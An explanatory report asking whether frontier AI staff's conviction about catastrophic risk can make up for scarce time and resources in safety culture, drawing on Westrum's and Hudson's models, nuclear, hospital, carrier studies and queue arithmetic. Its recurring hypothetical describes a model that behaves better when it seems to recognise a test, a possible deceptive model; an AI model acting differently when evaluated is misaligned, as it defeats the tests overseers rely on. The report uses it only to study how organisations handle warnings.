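# Can staff belief in catastrophic AI risk make up for a lack of time and resources in building a safety culture?

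## What are generative safety culture, slack and shared conviction?

Safety culture means the shared habits and beliefs that shape how people in an organisation deal with danger. The term spread after the Chernobyl nuclear accident of 1986, and researchers now apply it to oil platforms, hospitals, airlines and building sites. Many of them rank organisations in five stages. At the top stage, called generative, people at every level look for danger, pass on bad news freely and act on it before anyone gets hurt.

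All that looking and acting takes time, and the usual view is that an organisation needs some slack to do it, meaning hours, people and money beyond what its current output requires. Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, are short of slack because they are racing one another. But many of their employees sincerely believe that the technology they are building could cause a catastrophe. The question is whether this shared conviction can make up for the shortage of slack.

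Part of the case for caring about safety culture comes from comparisons like one in the psychologist James Reason's *Engineering a Safety Culture* (1997). Airlines in 1995 flew much the same aircraft, with crews trained to very similar standards. Yet a passenger's risk of being in a fatal accident ranged from 1 in 11 million on the best carriers to 1 in 260,000 on the worst, a factor of 42. Reason attributed most of that gap to safety culture. He granted that national and company resources would play some part, but the comparison cannot separate their effect from that of culture, as this report's question requires.

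### Westrum's three types

The sociologist Ron Westrum sorted organisations into three types by how they handle information, especially warnings. In a pathological organisation, people use information to attack or bargain with one another. In a bureaucratic organisation, people follow rules and guard their departments' territory, so warnings travel only through official channels. In a generative organisation, people care most about the mission and get warnings to whoever needs them. Westrum thought leaders largely determine an organisation's type, because staff quickly learn what their leaders reward.

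The Leiden safety researcher Patrick Hudson, in *Safety Management and Safety Culture*, gives Westrum's scheme as six marks that an outsider could in principle observe. In slightly plainer words they are:

| Mark | Pathological | Bureaucratic | Generative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Information | People hide it | People may ignore it | People actively seek it |
| Messengers with bad news | Managers punish them | Managers tolerate them | Managers train them |
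| Responsibility | People shirk it | Each department keeps to its own | People share it |
| Links between departments | Managers discourage them | Managers allow them, without enthusiasm | Managers reward them |
| Failure | People cover it up | Managers deal justly with whoever failed | People ask what caused it |
| New ideas | Managers crush them | They make trouble | Managers welcome them |

Suppose an engineer at an AI company notices, two days before a release, that the new model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. In a pathological company, the engineer keeps quiet because the last person who spoke up was punished. In a bureaucratic company, the engineer files a report with the correct team, which reads it the week after the release. In a generative company, people from three other teams are looking at the result by the evening, and somebody asks why the earlier tests missed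 it. Only the generative response takes up several people's day and may delay the release.

The marks translate fairly directly into survey questions. *Generative organizational culture*, a guide from DORA, a research programme on software teams, describes a survey in which employees rate six statements from 1 to 7 and their answers are averaged. The statements include whether people can report bad news without being punished and whether the team treats failures mainly as chances to improve the system. DORA researchers found that generative culture predicts how well technology organisations deliver software.

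That finding is encouraging, because software companies are more like AI developers than oil platforms are. But good information flow helps people reach whatever goal they have, including shipping faster. A company could score high on all six marks and use its excellent communication to win a race it should not be running. The marks don't show what a company puts first when safety and output conflict, and a generative *safety* culture also has to put safety first.

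### From three types to five stages

Hudson, the psychologist Dianne Parker and their colleagues turned the three types into a ladder while working with the oil and gas industry. They renamed "bureaucratic" as "calculative" and added a new stage on either side of it. Goncalves Filho and Waterson write in *Maturity Models and Safety Culture* that the changes were meant partly to classify organisations more finely and partly to use words that employees in the industry would recognise.

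People in a pathological organisation, the lowest stage, care mainly about not getting caught. A reactive organisation makes a great effort after each accident. A calculative one has audits, statistics and a management system for every hazard, and may have an impressive record, but its people still treat safety as an addition to the real work. People in a proactive organisation search for problems that have not yet caused an accident. Hudson's slogan for the generative stage is "safety is how we do business round here". He equates this stage with high-reliability organisations, such as aircraft carriers, that run hazardous operations with very few serious accidents.

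Hudson doubts that an organization can skip a stage, because a proactive culture includes the systems that a calculative culture builds. If he is right, a young company full of frightened people cannot reach the top stage through fear alone. It still has to set up incident reports, hazard lists and reviews, which is slow, tedious work.

The ladder itself also includes slack. In a more detailed table, which Hudson presented in *Safety Culture* (1999), the proactive stage includes time and resources for improvements even before accidents happen. Taken literally, this means a company with no slack can't reach the fourth stage or the fifth, whatever its staff believe. Because that reading would settle the whole question by definition, there is reason to interpret the table less strictly.

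However, Hudson also argues that advanced cultures spend less time on safety than less advanced ones, because much of the paperwork at the lower stages exists only to make up for a lack of trust. In his table, the generative organisation has a small safety department and needs no special safety meetings. He draws on experience in the oil industry and does not measure the hours saved. Still, the idea is plausible, and it suggests that organisations might need slack more to reach the generative stage than to stay there.

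Organisations also fall back to lower stages, and the people inside may not notice. Every organisation above the pathological stage professes to value safety highly, so the professed values stay the same while the beliefs and practices decay. Managers who drop a practice can then defend themselves by pointing to the values, a defence Hudson calls specious. A mission statement is therefore poor evidence of a company's stage, at least once the company is past the pathological one.

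### How well have researchers tested the ladder?

The safety culture ladder has not been tested very well, considering how many organisations use it. Hudson reported that his detailed table reliably told cultures apart in oil and gas, and Hudson, Parker and Lawrie (2006), in *Investigating employee perceptions of a framework of safety culture maturity*, then studied how employees saw the framework. Later work by others has been less thorough. Goncalves Filho and Waterson reviewed 41 publications on ladders of this kind, about two thirds of which used levels based on Westrum's. Eighteen of the 41 reported no check of reliability (whether the tool gives consistent results) or validity (whether it measures what it claims to). Only one reported a reliability check and all four kinds of validity the reviewers looked for.

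*Safety culture maturity models in occupational safety and health*, a newer review by Curti, Gallo and colleagues, covers studies from 2021 to early 2024 and finds much the same. Of the twelve studies that developed a new model, five tested its reliability and two validated it.

Hardly anyone has watched an organisation climb the ladder, which is a worse problem than the missing statistics. Goncalves Filho and Waterson quote the safety scientist Andrew Hale, who wrote in 2006 that "we know little or nothing" about whether an organisation can move up the scale, and called for studies that follow companies over years. The two reviewers add that beliefs about safety can strengthen, fade and relapse within short periods, which fits badly with a steady climb. They also cite a study of one Norwegian oil and gas platform in which a questionnaire and a qualitative description gave dramatically different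 accounts of the same culture.

The six marks still have some use despite these problems, because it is informative to learn that a company punished a messenger or that managers delayed a launch to look into a failure. But a claim that an AI developer stands at stage three and a half would be of very little use, and survey results deserve less trust than a record of what people did when a warning arrived.

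### Slack

Nohria and Gulati (1997) define slack as the pool of resources an organisation has beyond the minimum it needs to produce a given level of output. Using survey data from 264 departments, they found that a moderate amount of slack is best for innovation. Too little makes people avoid any experiment whose success is uncertain, while too much leads to complacency and lax controls.

Nohria and Gulati were writing about innovation, and the same curve may not hold for safety. The argument about the lower end of the curve does seem to apply, though. Investigating an odd test result is also work with an uncertain benefit, because most odd results turn out to be nothing, and a manager with no spare time will be tempted to assume that this one is nothing too.

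For an AI developer, slack comes in several forms that do not easily replace one another:

- Time is the gap between when a model could ship and when it has to.
- Staff means people who can drop what they are doing to look at a problem, and who know enough to be of use.
- Computing power matters because safety experiments run on the same scarce chips as product training.
- Redundancy is deliberate duplication, such as a second safeguard in case the first fails or a second team that repeats an important test.
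- Conceptual slack is a term from the political scientist Paul Schulman, who studied a nuclear power station. It means that an organisation keeps several competing views of the same hazard alive, so that somebody is likely to doubt the prevailing one.

Conceptual slack is the exception, because shared conviction might reduce it. If everyone at a company fears the same catastrophe for the same reasons, fewer people are left to notice danger from another source.

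Slack is also hard to measure. The abstract of *Modeling Organizational Slack* calls it "a fairly ambiguous construct", and the paper's model relies on financial data from 30 computer firms. Such data would make an AI company that had just raised several billion dollars appear to have plenty of slack, even if it had committed every chip for the next year and its engineers were working weekends. Money can eventually buy most other forms of slack, but not fast enough to help two days before a release. The slack that matters for safety is what people can use for safety work when they need it.

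### Shared conviction and authority

Shared conviction here means a sincere belief, held by much of an organisation's staff, that the organisation's own technology could cause a catastrophe. The term does not cover what staff do about that belief or what the company says in public.

The best reason to expect conviction to help is Hudson's account of how people behave under pressure. He argues that when knowledge and belief clash, people usually act on the deeper-seated belief, so a workforce that merely knows the safety rules may stop behaving safely when times get hard. He describes the generative stage as a state of "chronic unease", in which people take no comfort from a long run without accidents. Managers in most industries struggle to produce that attitude, but an AI company can get some of it by recruiting people who are already worried.

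Believing that superhuman AI might one day destroy humanity gives staff some chronic unease, but perhaps not the most useful part of it. Chronic unease is about the immediate work, such as a particular valve or tonight's shift. The belief is about a much larger danger that is much further from the task at hand, and a person could hold it sincerely while skimming the log files. Hudson also pairs the unease with confidence that people can cope when things go wrong, and fear of a catastrophe does not provide that confidence.

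Reason is more doubtful about belief as a starting point. A bad accident can produce dramatic conversions to the "safety faith", he writes, but they are often short-lived. In his view, shared practices shape an organisation's culture more than shared values do, and a safety culture grows slowly out of practical measures such as a reporting scheme that people trust. He still sees a role for fear, and says that the power of a safety culture comes from "not forgetting to be afraid". But he thinks that when nothing bad has happened yet, the best way to stay wary is to keep collecting data on incidents and near misses, which takes staff and a working system. So conviction matters on Reason's account too, but it needs something like this data to sustain it. The answer to the larger question depends partly on whether practices mostly produce belief or belief mostly produces practices.

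Authority is the recognised power to delay, change or stop work, or to command resources for safety. It is easily overlooked in talk about culture. The sociologist Susan Silbey argues that such talk obscures the different interests and power relations inside complex organisations, and often directs attention to low-level workers, who end up being held responsible for the consequences. Blaming a disaster on culture lets people avoid asking who could have stopped it. Hudson, who is far friendlier to the idea of safety culture, makes a similar point. He writes that strong management may overcome a resistant workforce, but that there is little hope when management is the obstacle, because managers will impose the old ways on even the most proactive workforce.

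Conviction, slack and authority can each exist without the others. A manager may have the authority to halt a launch but no time to test anything, while a researcher with a free month may have no say over the launch. Either of them may be very afraid of the model or not think about its risks at all. The distinction matters when reading evidence, because any of the three could explain why a company handled a warning well, and readers may be tempted to credit whichever makes the best story.

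### Substitutes or complements?

Two things are substitutes if one can replace the other, and complements if each is of little use alone. The question is whether conviction and slack are substitutes or complements in producing a generative safety culture. Some made-up numbers help to illustrate how much depends on the answer. Nobody has measured conviction or slack on a scale from 0 to 1, and nobody knows the right formula for combining them.

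A company scoring 0.9 for conviction and 0.1 for slack, on a scale from 0 to 1, could get very different scores for its culture depending on how the two combine. If they are full substitutes, a point of one is worth as much as a point of the other, and the culture scores their average, 0.5. If they are partial substitutes, a shortage of one reduces the value of the other. The geometric mean (the square root of 0.9 × 0.1) has this property and gives 0.3. If each is indispensable, the culture can be no better than the scarcer of the two, and it scores 0.1.

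The rules also disagree about what the company should do next:

| How conviction and slack combine | Conviction 0.9, slack 0.1 | Slack rises to 0.2 | Conviction rises to 1.0 | Slack rises to 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full substitutes (average) | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.70 |
| Partial substitutes (geometric mean) | 0.30 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Each indispensable (lower score) | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

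If slack and conviction are full substitutes, adding a little of either raises the score by the same amount. If they are partial substitutes, the extra slack raises it about seven or eight times as much as the extra conviction. If each is indispensable, hiring more worried people does not raise the score at all, while a small amount of free time doubles it. This suggests that observing a company that already has plenty of conviction as it gains or loses slack would be more informative than any number of surveys showing that its staff are afraid.

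All three rules treat the amount of slack as given, but it may not be. Slack depends partly on decisions about deadlines, hiring and who gets the chips, so people convinced of the risk can create slack if they have authority over those decisions. This is a fourth possibility, in which conviction creates slack instead of replacing it. The last column of the table shows the effect of raising slack from 0.1 to 0.5. Every score goes up, and the gap between the scores under the most and least hopeful rules shrinks from 0.4 to 0.2, so it matters less which rule is true.

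They may not use that power to create slack. Someone who believes that AI could be catastrophic may conclude that everybody should slow down, or that careful people should build it first, and trying to build it first uses up slack.

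## What does slack do for a safety culture?

Spare time in an engineer's week improves safety only when the engineer uses it for work such as investigating an odd test result or finding out why a fault keeps coming back. Slack in equipment and schedules also helps, because a spare safety system can take over from one that has failed, and a spare week lets a team stop work without missing a deadline. Shared belief in catastrophic risk could probably make up for a lack of some kinds of slack more easily than others. Worried engineers may well look harder at an odd result, but their worry doesn't give the team more time before a deadline.

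### Noticing odd events

Budget cuts at a very safe nuclear plant let Marcus and Nichols (1999), in *On the Edge*, study the role slack had played there. They compared two American plants, which they called Medallion Juncture and Peninsula Haven, that used the same reactor technology and had started up at about the same time. Industry experts considered Medallion "world class", while Peninsula had a reputation as one of the country's most troubled plants. Marcus and Nichols interviewed 24 people on the two management teams in 1992 and 1994.

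Before the cuts, Medallion's staff actively looked for problems. They examined all the major components every five years, and they gave the reactors extra inspections even after a supplier had assured them these were unnecessary. When a problem arose, managers appointed a team from several departments to study it, and up to 100 people had to read the team's report. Peninsula's staff dealt with each problem as it arose. Their managers bought one programme after another from consultants and seldom followed through.

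Then Medallion's managers had to cut their budget by as much as 4%. The engineers responsible for the plant's systems took on more work and were no longer sure they could be as watchful as before. Managers scheduled one of the shortest refuelling shutdowns in the plant's history, and staff had to improvise when unexpected jobs came up. In one incident, some people present detected a problem, but those in charge did not acknowledge it. The staff involved were newer, less experienced and less assertive than their predecessors. Management responded to such failures with closer supervision, more paperwork and more controls.

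On the safety culture ladder, this looks like a fall from the proactive stage to somewhere between reactive and calculative. Marcus and Nichols describe it as a shift from anticipating problems to reacting to them, and they do not report that anyone at Medallion had stopped caring about reactor safety.

They call this movement "drift". A drifting plant moves towards the border of safe operation, often without crossing it, and the people inside may find this hard to see. Warnings near the safety border tend to be weaker and more ambiguous than warnings about money. An overspent budget shows up in the monthly accounts, but a skipped inspection usually has no visible result.

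Marcus and Nichols measured drift using what the American nuclear regulator calls significant events, such as unexpected reactor behaviour or damage to important safety equipment. In an earlier analysis of 74 plants from 1980 to 1985, they and their colleagues had found that low profits in one period tended to be followed by more of these events in the next. Drift can also prompt a correction. Between 1985 and 1989, plants on the regulator's list of the worst suspected safety problems raised their spending on operations and maintenance by 77%, compared with 36% at other plants, though some of that slack came only because an outside regulator had noticed the problems.

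A 4% cut is small and unlikely to explain everything that happened at Medallion. At about the same time, the plant was ageing, experienced people were being replaced and the regulator was becoming stricter. Marcus and Nichols had also picked two extreme plants, and one of the best plants in the country was more likely to get worse than better whatever its budget. They also warn that the 74-plant analysis used many variables on few plants. The case is better evidence of how a shortage of slack dulls attention than of how large the effect is.

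### Finding causes

After staff notice a fault, somebody still has to find out why it happened. In *Why Hospitals Don't Learn from Failures*, Tucker and Edmondson (2003) studied how often nurses do this. They observed 26 nurses at nine hospitals for 239 hours and recorded 194 failures. Of these, 28 were errors, such as forgetting a patient's medicine. The other 166 were what they call "problems", where something a nurse needed was missing, late or broken, or something else got in the way.

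One nurse on a night shift ran out of clean linen, so she took some from another unit. Her patients got clean beds, but the other unit may have run short. In Tucker and Edmondson's study, nurses handled 93% of problems this way, doing only what it took to carry on. Only 7% of their responses went further, even though merely telling somebody about the problem counted as going further. *Turn Short-Term Fixes Into Long-Term Remedies*, an account of this line of research in the trade magazine PSQH, adds that the system changed in only one instance.

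These nurses were committed. Nine out of ten of those observed for a full shift stayed an average of 45 unpaid minutes afterwards to finish looking after their patients. One woke at four in the morning, remembered something she had forgotten to tell the next nurse, and phoned the ward. The nurses put all of this effort into caring for patients and almost none into fixing the causes of the failures. Tucker told the Harvard Gazette (2002) that once a nurse has given patients what they need, "there's nothing left over".

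The nurses' dedication also hid the failures. When a nurse quietly finds more linen, the supply department has no reason to think anything went wrong. Patching problems took an average of 33 minutes of each eight-hour shift, and Tucker and Edmondson estimated that a 200-bed hospital lost about $256,000 worth of nursing time a year this way. Working on the causes might therefore have saved at least as much time as it took, but the nurses would first have needed time to do it.

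A lack of slack does not fully explain this. About 70% of the dozen nurses interviewed believed that their managers expected them to cope with daily disruptions alone, and most of those asked found it gratifying to work around an obstacle. Tucker and Edmondson did not compare busy nurses with less busy ones, so their study cannot show how much more the nurses would have worked on the causes of problems if they had had a few free hours. About a third of the observation time was also at one small hospital. However, the researchers had sought out hospitals with reputations for excellent nursing, which makes the 93% figure more worrying.

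Conviction should help AI companies learn from faults more than it helps hospitals. Nurses' devotion to the patient in the bed draws their attention away from the system, while someone who fears that a whole class of AI models will fail dangerously has more reason to ask what caused a fault. But that person also has a product team waiting, and patching the fault is usually quicker than finding its cause.

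### Redundancy and spare capacity

Some slack consists of equipment, and commitment is a poor replacement for it. When gas escaped from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, in 1984 and killed thousands of people, at least seven of the plant's backup systems were out of operation, including the refrigeration system and the scrubber meant to clean escaping gas. Marcus and Nichols note that the plant had lost money for three years in a row, and that managers had laid off workers and deferred maintenance. However much the workers feared the gas, they would still have needed a working scrubber. Fear might have led them to demand repairs, but someone with the authority to pay for the repairs would have had to agree.

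Spare capacity gives similar protection in ordinary operations. The sociologist Charles Perrow argued that accidents become more likely in complex systems when the parts are tightly coupled, with so little time or stock between steps that trouble spreads before anybody can intervene. *The differing impacts of operational and financial slack on occupational safety* (Wiengarten, Fan and colleagues, 2017) tested a version of this idea on data from 3,945 listed US firms over several years. It separated operational slack, such as spare capacity and inventory, from financial slack, such as the ability to borrow more or spend retained earnings.

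Firms that reduced their operational slack harmed their workers more, though less so when they had more financial slack. The researchers suggest that money lets a firm train its workers, hire safety experts or develop new processes. They also cite earlier research on US manufacturers, which found that a 1% rise in capacity use was associated with a 0.69% rise in workplace injuries. The finding about financial slack is mildly encouraging for an AI developer with billions of dollars and no free time, because money can apparently make up for part of a shortage of operational slack.

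This evidence needs some caution, though. Wiengarten and colleagues studied safety violations, which are an indirect guide to injuries because they depend partly on what inspectors look for. The firms' levels of slack were not randomly assigned, so poor management might explain both excessive cuts to spare capacity and safety violations. Harm to factory workers is also frequent enough for managers to learn from it, whereas a company trying to prevent something that has never happened gets much less feedback about whether it has cut too much.

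### Stopping without missing a deadline

People who have to finish their work today have no time to stop and fix problems. In *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001), a supervisor at a car company describes how team leaders responded when told that a fifth of their output was garbage and that they should stop the line and fix the problem: "I can't hit my pack count without running like crazy." The pack count was the number of finished parts they had to deliver, so stopping to improve the parts meant failing by their managers' measure.

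Slack also affects how much authority a person needs to act on a safety concern. Suppose an engineer at an AI company wants to repeat a worrying safety test, which takes three days. If the release schedule has five spare working days, the engineer can repeat the test and tell people afterwards. With no spare days, someone senior has to delay the release. That person will reasonably ask for strong evidence that the delay is necessary, but the engineer needs the three days to get it, and so may not be able to repeat the test.

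Deadlines set by investors seem to have a similar effect. ISHN, a trade magazine on workplace safety, reported research showing that firms which just met or narrowly beat investors' earnings expectations had injury rates roughly 12% higher than other firms. The researchers inferred from signs in these firms' accounts that they had cut safety-related spending to reach the target. In Insurance Journal's *How Employer Cash Flow Impacts Workplace Safety* (2016), the researcher Wardlaw plausibly suggests that firms cut safety first because injuries cost them a great deal over the years, through lawsuits and lost staff, whereas debts must be paid within the quarter.

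### The capability trap

Repenning and Sterman argue that a shortage of slack gets worse by itself, through a loop they call the capability trap. "Capability" here means how well an organisation's way of working produces results, not how capable an AI model is.

The loop begins when managers want more output and press their staff for it. People first work longer hours. When they can't work any longer, they skip maintenance, training, documentation and looking for the causes of problems. Output rises at once, because machines and procedures take a while to decay, and for some time the shortcut seems to have worked. Then faults accumulate and output falls. Managers respond with more pressure, which leaves even less time for the work that would have prevented the faults.

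Managers can repeat this loop several times without recognising it. Repenning and Sterman give the example of a manager who wants each person to do the equivalent of six more hours of productive work a week. Staff find two of those hours by cutting breaks and other unproductive time, and take the other four from training and improvement. The manager sees six extra hours of work and concludes that people had been slacking, so the pressure seems three times as effective as it really was. The company then promotes the people who rescue late projects, and they become senior managers who value rescues.

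At the chemical company Du Pont, the trap even cost money. A 1991 comparison showed that Du Pont spent 10–30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the best companies in its industry, yet its equipment ran 10–15% less of the time. Its mechanics were too busy repairing breakdowns to prevent them. Plants that adopted a planned maintenance programme cut their direct maintenance costs by an average of 20%, while costs rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that did not.

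Getting out usually requires some slack at the start, because performance gets worse before it gets better. At BP's oil refinery in Lima, Ohio, maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months of a similar programme. The average time between pump failures later rose from 12 months to 58, and safety incidents and lost hours fell to a quarter of their former level.

Lima also provides some of the best evidence for the view that belief matters more than slack. A team there stopped the wasteful burning of butane in two weeks, for $5,000, and saved $1.5 million a year. Some of them had known about the waste for eight years and could have stopped it at any time. According to Repenning and Sterman, only the belief that they had no time or resources and could never make a difference had held them back. So at least some of the shortage of slack was imaginary. But the belief that helped was confidence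 that improvement was possible, not fear of a catastrophe. Managers had also agreed to tolerate higher costs for months. And BP had announced that it would close the refinery, which gave the people who stayed an unusually good reason to try.

Repenning and Sterman drew on more than a dozen case studies, but they developed the theory from two projects at one carmaker, as they explain in *Capability Traps and Self-Confirming Attribution Errors in the Dynamics of Process Improvement*. They then recognised the pattern in almost every organisation they studied, which might mean that it is very common or just easy to see once you are looking for it.

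Fear alone may not stop the loop. *Preventing Accidents and Building a Culture of Safety* (Lyneis and Madnick, 2009) uses a computer simulation to explore a similar case, an organisation with a backlog of tasks, limited staff and safety rules that take time to follow. When the workload rises by 5% and only employees' fear of getting hurt protects safety, people cut corners and incidents settle at a permanently higher rate. If managers also insist on the rules whenever incidents become too frequent, the rate returns almost to where it began.

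That second result depends on the extra work arriving in one clear step. Lyneis and Madnick also let the workload fluctuate at random around an unchanged average. Little happened for about 15 months. Then a busy spell led people to cut corners, the organisation adjusted its staffing to the faster pace, and it no longer had enough people to stop cutting corners. Incidents stayed low only when managers set staffing levels on the assumption that everybody would follow every rule. Learning from incidents brought large and lasting benefits under that policy and far smaller ones without it.

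Fear's failure in this simulation is weaker evidence than it appears, because Lyneis and Madnick assumed that fear has a weak effect. They based this assumption on research into ordinary workplaces, where few people expect to be hurt on a given day. Fear could have a stronger effect in a company full of people who expect a catastrophe. The result about fluctuations is harder to dismiss. An organisation staffed for its average workload can lose its safety habits in busy months even if the average never changes.

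### A queue of safety concerns

The same problem with averages appears in a much simpler model, in which one reviewer at an AI company handles every safety concern that staff raise. The concerns arrive at random and take a day each on average, though some take an hour and others most of a week. In the simplest queue model, a concern waits an average of u/(1 − u) days before the reviewer starts on it, where u is the share of time the reviewer is busy.

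| Share of time busy | Free days in a 20-day month | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 day |
| 80% | 4 | 4 days |
| 90% | 2 | 9 days |
| 95% | 1 | 19 days |

Concerns sometimes arrive in bunches, and the reviewer can catch up only in spare time. Going from 80% busy to 95% removes three quarters of that spare time, so the wait grows almost fivefold. If every concern took exactly one day, the waits would be half as long but would still grow almost fivefold.

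If staff become more worried and raise 19% more concerns, the average wait for a reviewer who was busy half the time rises from 1 day to about 1.5. For a reviewer who was busy 80% of the time, it rises from 4 days to 19, because that reviewer is now busy 95% of the time. With 25% more concerns, the same reviewer would have no free time and the queue would grow without limit. So when reviewers have little slack, stronger conviction lengthens the queue, and an urgent warning may wait nearly four working weeks behind other concerns.

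The reviewer could take the most urgent concerns first. This would get obvious emergencies reviewed sooner, but it would not shorten the average wait, because concerns that look minor, as early signs of serious trouble often do, would wait longer.

Hiring a second reviewer works much better. If two equally fast reviewers shared the load that kept one busy 95% of the time, the average wait would fall from 19 days to about a third of a day. Each would also be free slightly more than half the time, so to a manager looking for savings, they would appear to be two people doing one person's job.

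Queues of this kind can also shrink because people give up on reporting problems. A nurse told Tucker and Edmondson that colleagues used to suggest changes, but "No one seems to listen and now no one bothers trying." If employees at an AI company stop raising concerns because nobody answers them, the reviewer catches up and managers may conclude that the product has become safer. The model leaves out the hopeful possibility that staff who believe in the risk start reviewing concerns themselves. That would supply the missing capacity, but the hours would have to come from their other work or their evenings.

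### Can an organisation have too much slack?

Nohria and Gulati's survey suggests that more slack is not always better for innovation. *Is slack good or bad for innovation?* (1996) describes an inverted U, with innovation highest at a moderate level of slack. It attributes this pattern to slack encouraging people to experiment while also weakening the discipline with which they run their projects. Beyond some point, the loss of discipline outweighs the gain from experimenting.

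Safety work could plausibly follow the same curve. A team with unlimited time might investigate whatever its members find interesting and never decide whether a model is fit for release, or it might grow complacent because nothing has gone wrong for years. But Nohria and Gulati studied only two multinational companies and did not measure safety, so the location of their peak is not a guide to how much slack a hazardous organisation needs. A developer struggling to find three days for a test would almost certainly benefit from more slack.

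Conviction can also counter the complacency that slack may bring. People who fear the technology have less reason to relax in a quiet month and more reason to spend it on safety. If so, conviction is most valuable to organisations that have some slack to direct towards safety, and the two would be complements at the high-slack end of the curve.

A further objection is that companies often spend spare money on things other than safety. Safety+Health's *Employers choose production over safety when business is good, Yale researcher says* reports research on US mines led by the economist Kerwin Charles. When the price of a mineral rose by 1%, serious injuries and deaths in the mines rose by 0.15% and safety violations by 0.13%. Mine owners had more money for safer equipment, but every hour of digging had also become more valuable. This fits the distinction between financial and operational slack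 quite well, because a boom can give a company more money while using up its spare time. AI developers that raise record sums to build faster are in much the same position as those mines.

Pagell and colleagues (2020), in *The Tension Between Worker Safety and Organization Survival*, followed more than 100,000 organisations in Oregon over 25 years. Those that provided a safe workplace had significantly lower odds of survival and did not last as long. Anthony Veltri, one of the researchers, explains in INFORMS's *New Research Suggests Safe Work Protocols Can Increase the Likelihood the Business will Fail* that as slack falls, productivity rises and accidents become more likely.

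Oregon's employers mostly dealt with ordinary injuries, and other people bore part of the cost. An AI catastrophe would fall even more heavily on people outside the company, so competition may reward a developer even less for preventing one. Staff who fear that outcome have a reason to accept slower growth, or even a greater risk that their employer fails, in return for more time, though the company's investors may not agree.

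## What can shared conviction achieve when time and resources are short?

Shared conviction can make up for a lack of time and resources only if it lets people do the same safety work in less time or persuades them to work more hours than the company pays for. There are reasonable arguments that it does both.

In the earlier example, an engineer notices, two days before a release, that a model behaves better when it seems to recognise a test. The engineer has to read the test results anyway, so noticing the oddity takes no extra time, only a habit of treating oddities as possible failures. Raising the concern also takes less time among people who share the fear of catastrophic AI risk, because nobody has to persuade them that a deceptive model would be a serious matter. Somebody may also stay late to repeat the test, much as the nurses in Tucker and Edmondson's study stayed after their shifts.

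Besides attracting recruits who are already worried, conviction may reduce the need for supervision. The psychologist Karl Weick argued in 1987 that strong shared cultures in general have this effect. If people hold the same assumptions about their work, managers can let them decide things on the spot and still expect the decisions to fit together. *Organizational culture as a source of high reliability* (2019), a summary of Weick's article on PSNet, a US government site about patient safety, says that he also recommended better communication, more delegation and praise for reliability.

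However, the shared assumptions Weick describes are about more than danger. Two engineers who are equally afraid of AI may still disagree about whether to slow down or to build it before others do, so fear can replace supervision only when people also agree on how to respond to the danger.

### Aircraft carriers and air traffic control

The best real-world examples of safe work under pressure come from studies of high-reliability organisations, which Berkeley researchers, later joined by Weick, began in the mid-1980s. They studied US Navy aircraft carriers, the American air traffic control system and a nuclear power plant.

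Aircraft carriers were the most extreme case. Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) observed two of them for *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*. Planes took off and landed on one short, moving runway, with fuel and live weapons close by. Much of the crew was about twenty years old. Half of the officers left each year, and nearly the whole crew changed about every forty months.

The safety record was still excellent. A cable stops each aircraft that lands on a carrier, and sailors have to set four engines below deck to suit the aircraft's weight and speed. A wrong setting can tear off the aircraft's hook or let the aircraft roll over the edge into the sea. By April 1987 the carrier Enterprise had handled 250,000 of these landings, or about a million settings, with no recorded setting error that lost an aircraft. Rochlin and colleagues estimated that serious uncorrected errors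 happened about once in a million settings. A typical deployment involved 30,000 to 40,000 settings, so a carrier would have one such error every 25 to 33 deployments.

Attitude seems to have been part of the reason. Reviewing three decades of this research in *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts writes that the organisations stayed reliable by combining control, backup systems and technology with a mindset that kept people alert to what was happening around them and what they might be missing. Roberts also cites earlier work by La Porte and Paula Consolini, who found such organisations reluctant to learn by trial and error because the first error might leave no chance to try again. Many people who fear an AI catastrophe believe something quite similar about AI.

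A young crew in a great hurry, with a strong sense of danger, did hazardous work with very few accidents. If these were all the relevant facts, they would be good evidence that conviction can make up for a lack of time and resources.

### What else the carriers had

The crews had very few spare seconds, but in other respects the Navy gave them a lot of slack.

Much of it was redundancy. Up to a dozen people in different parts of the ship might be listening while sailors set the engines for a landing, and crew members repeated the settings at two separate stations. A separate team worked each engine, so one team's mistake could not affect all four. In the ship's combat centre, several people were "just watching" their colleagues' work. The Navy also ran some units below capacity so that they could take over if another unit failed. Judged on efficiency alone, much of this would probably have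 looked wasteful.

The crews also had time to train. Before a deployment, they spent many weeks qualifying the deck to handle single aircraft, and many more practising with gradually larger numbers. Rochlin and colleagues thought the ship resembled a school, in which all but the most junior people were teaching as well as learning.

On one carrier, the Navy cut this preparation by two weeks to save money, so the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise at sea. They got through it, partly because the referees adjusted the evaluation, but the researchers saw higher risks to people and equipment. Officers and crew were openly unhappy with their performance, and morale suffered for some time afterwards.

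This is a single case, and the researchers give no accident rate for it. But it is one of the few examples of an organisation that lost some slack while its people remained committed. The crew's commitment got the exercise finished but did not stop the risk from rising.

Even the lowest-ranking sailor on the flight deck had the authority and the duty to halt flight operations when something was dangerous, without asking a superior first. Officers might criticise the decision later, but they did not punish sailors for being wrong and often congratulated them in public for being right. Without this authority, a frightened sailor would have had to find an officer while an aircraft was approaching.

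Air traffic control is an even weaker example of staying safe without slack. Controllers work under time pressure, but they deliberately stay well within safe limits, as Rochlin and colleagues note. For example, keeping aircraft five miles apart leaves a wide margin for error. Controllers also had long training and low turnover, and managers selected them carefully.

Having little time to act is therefore different from having little time to prepare. The carrier crews could respond well in seconds because the Navy had given them months of practice and extra people to catch their mistakes. An AI developer in a race is more likely to lack time to prepare. Its engineers can usually take a minute to think about a test result, but they may not have the weeks needed to design a better test.

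### When commitment hides a problem

The Navy's commitment also had a drawback. Rochlin and colleagues called it a "can-do" organisation whose people were reluctant to admit they were not ready until the situation was already dangerous. They worried that budget cuts would therefore do more harm than anybody reported. A crew's dedication could hide a shortage of slack, much as the nurses' dedication hid failures in their hospitals.

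Good habits can also fail quickly. The American submarine Greeneville hit a Japanese fishing boat in 2001, partly because a sonar operator and a technician did not question their commander's actions. All three presumably wanted to avoid a collision. According to APSF (2003), an anaesthesia safety newsletter, the operator's and technician's job descriptions required them to speak up, and the submarine's culture went from high to low reliability within hours.

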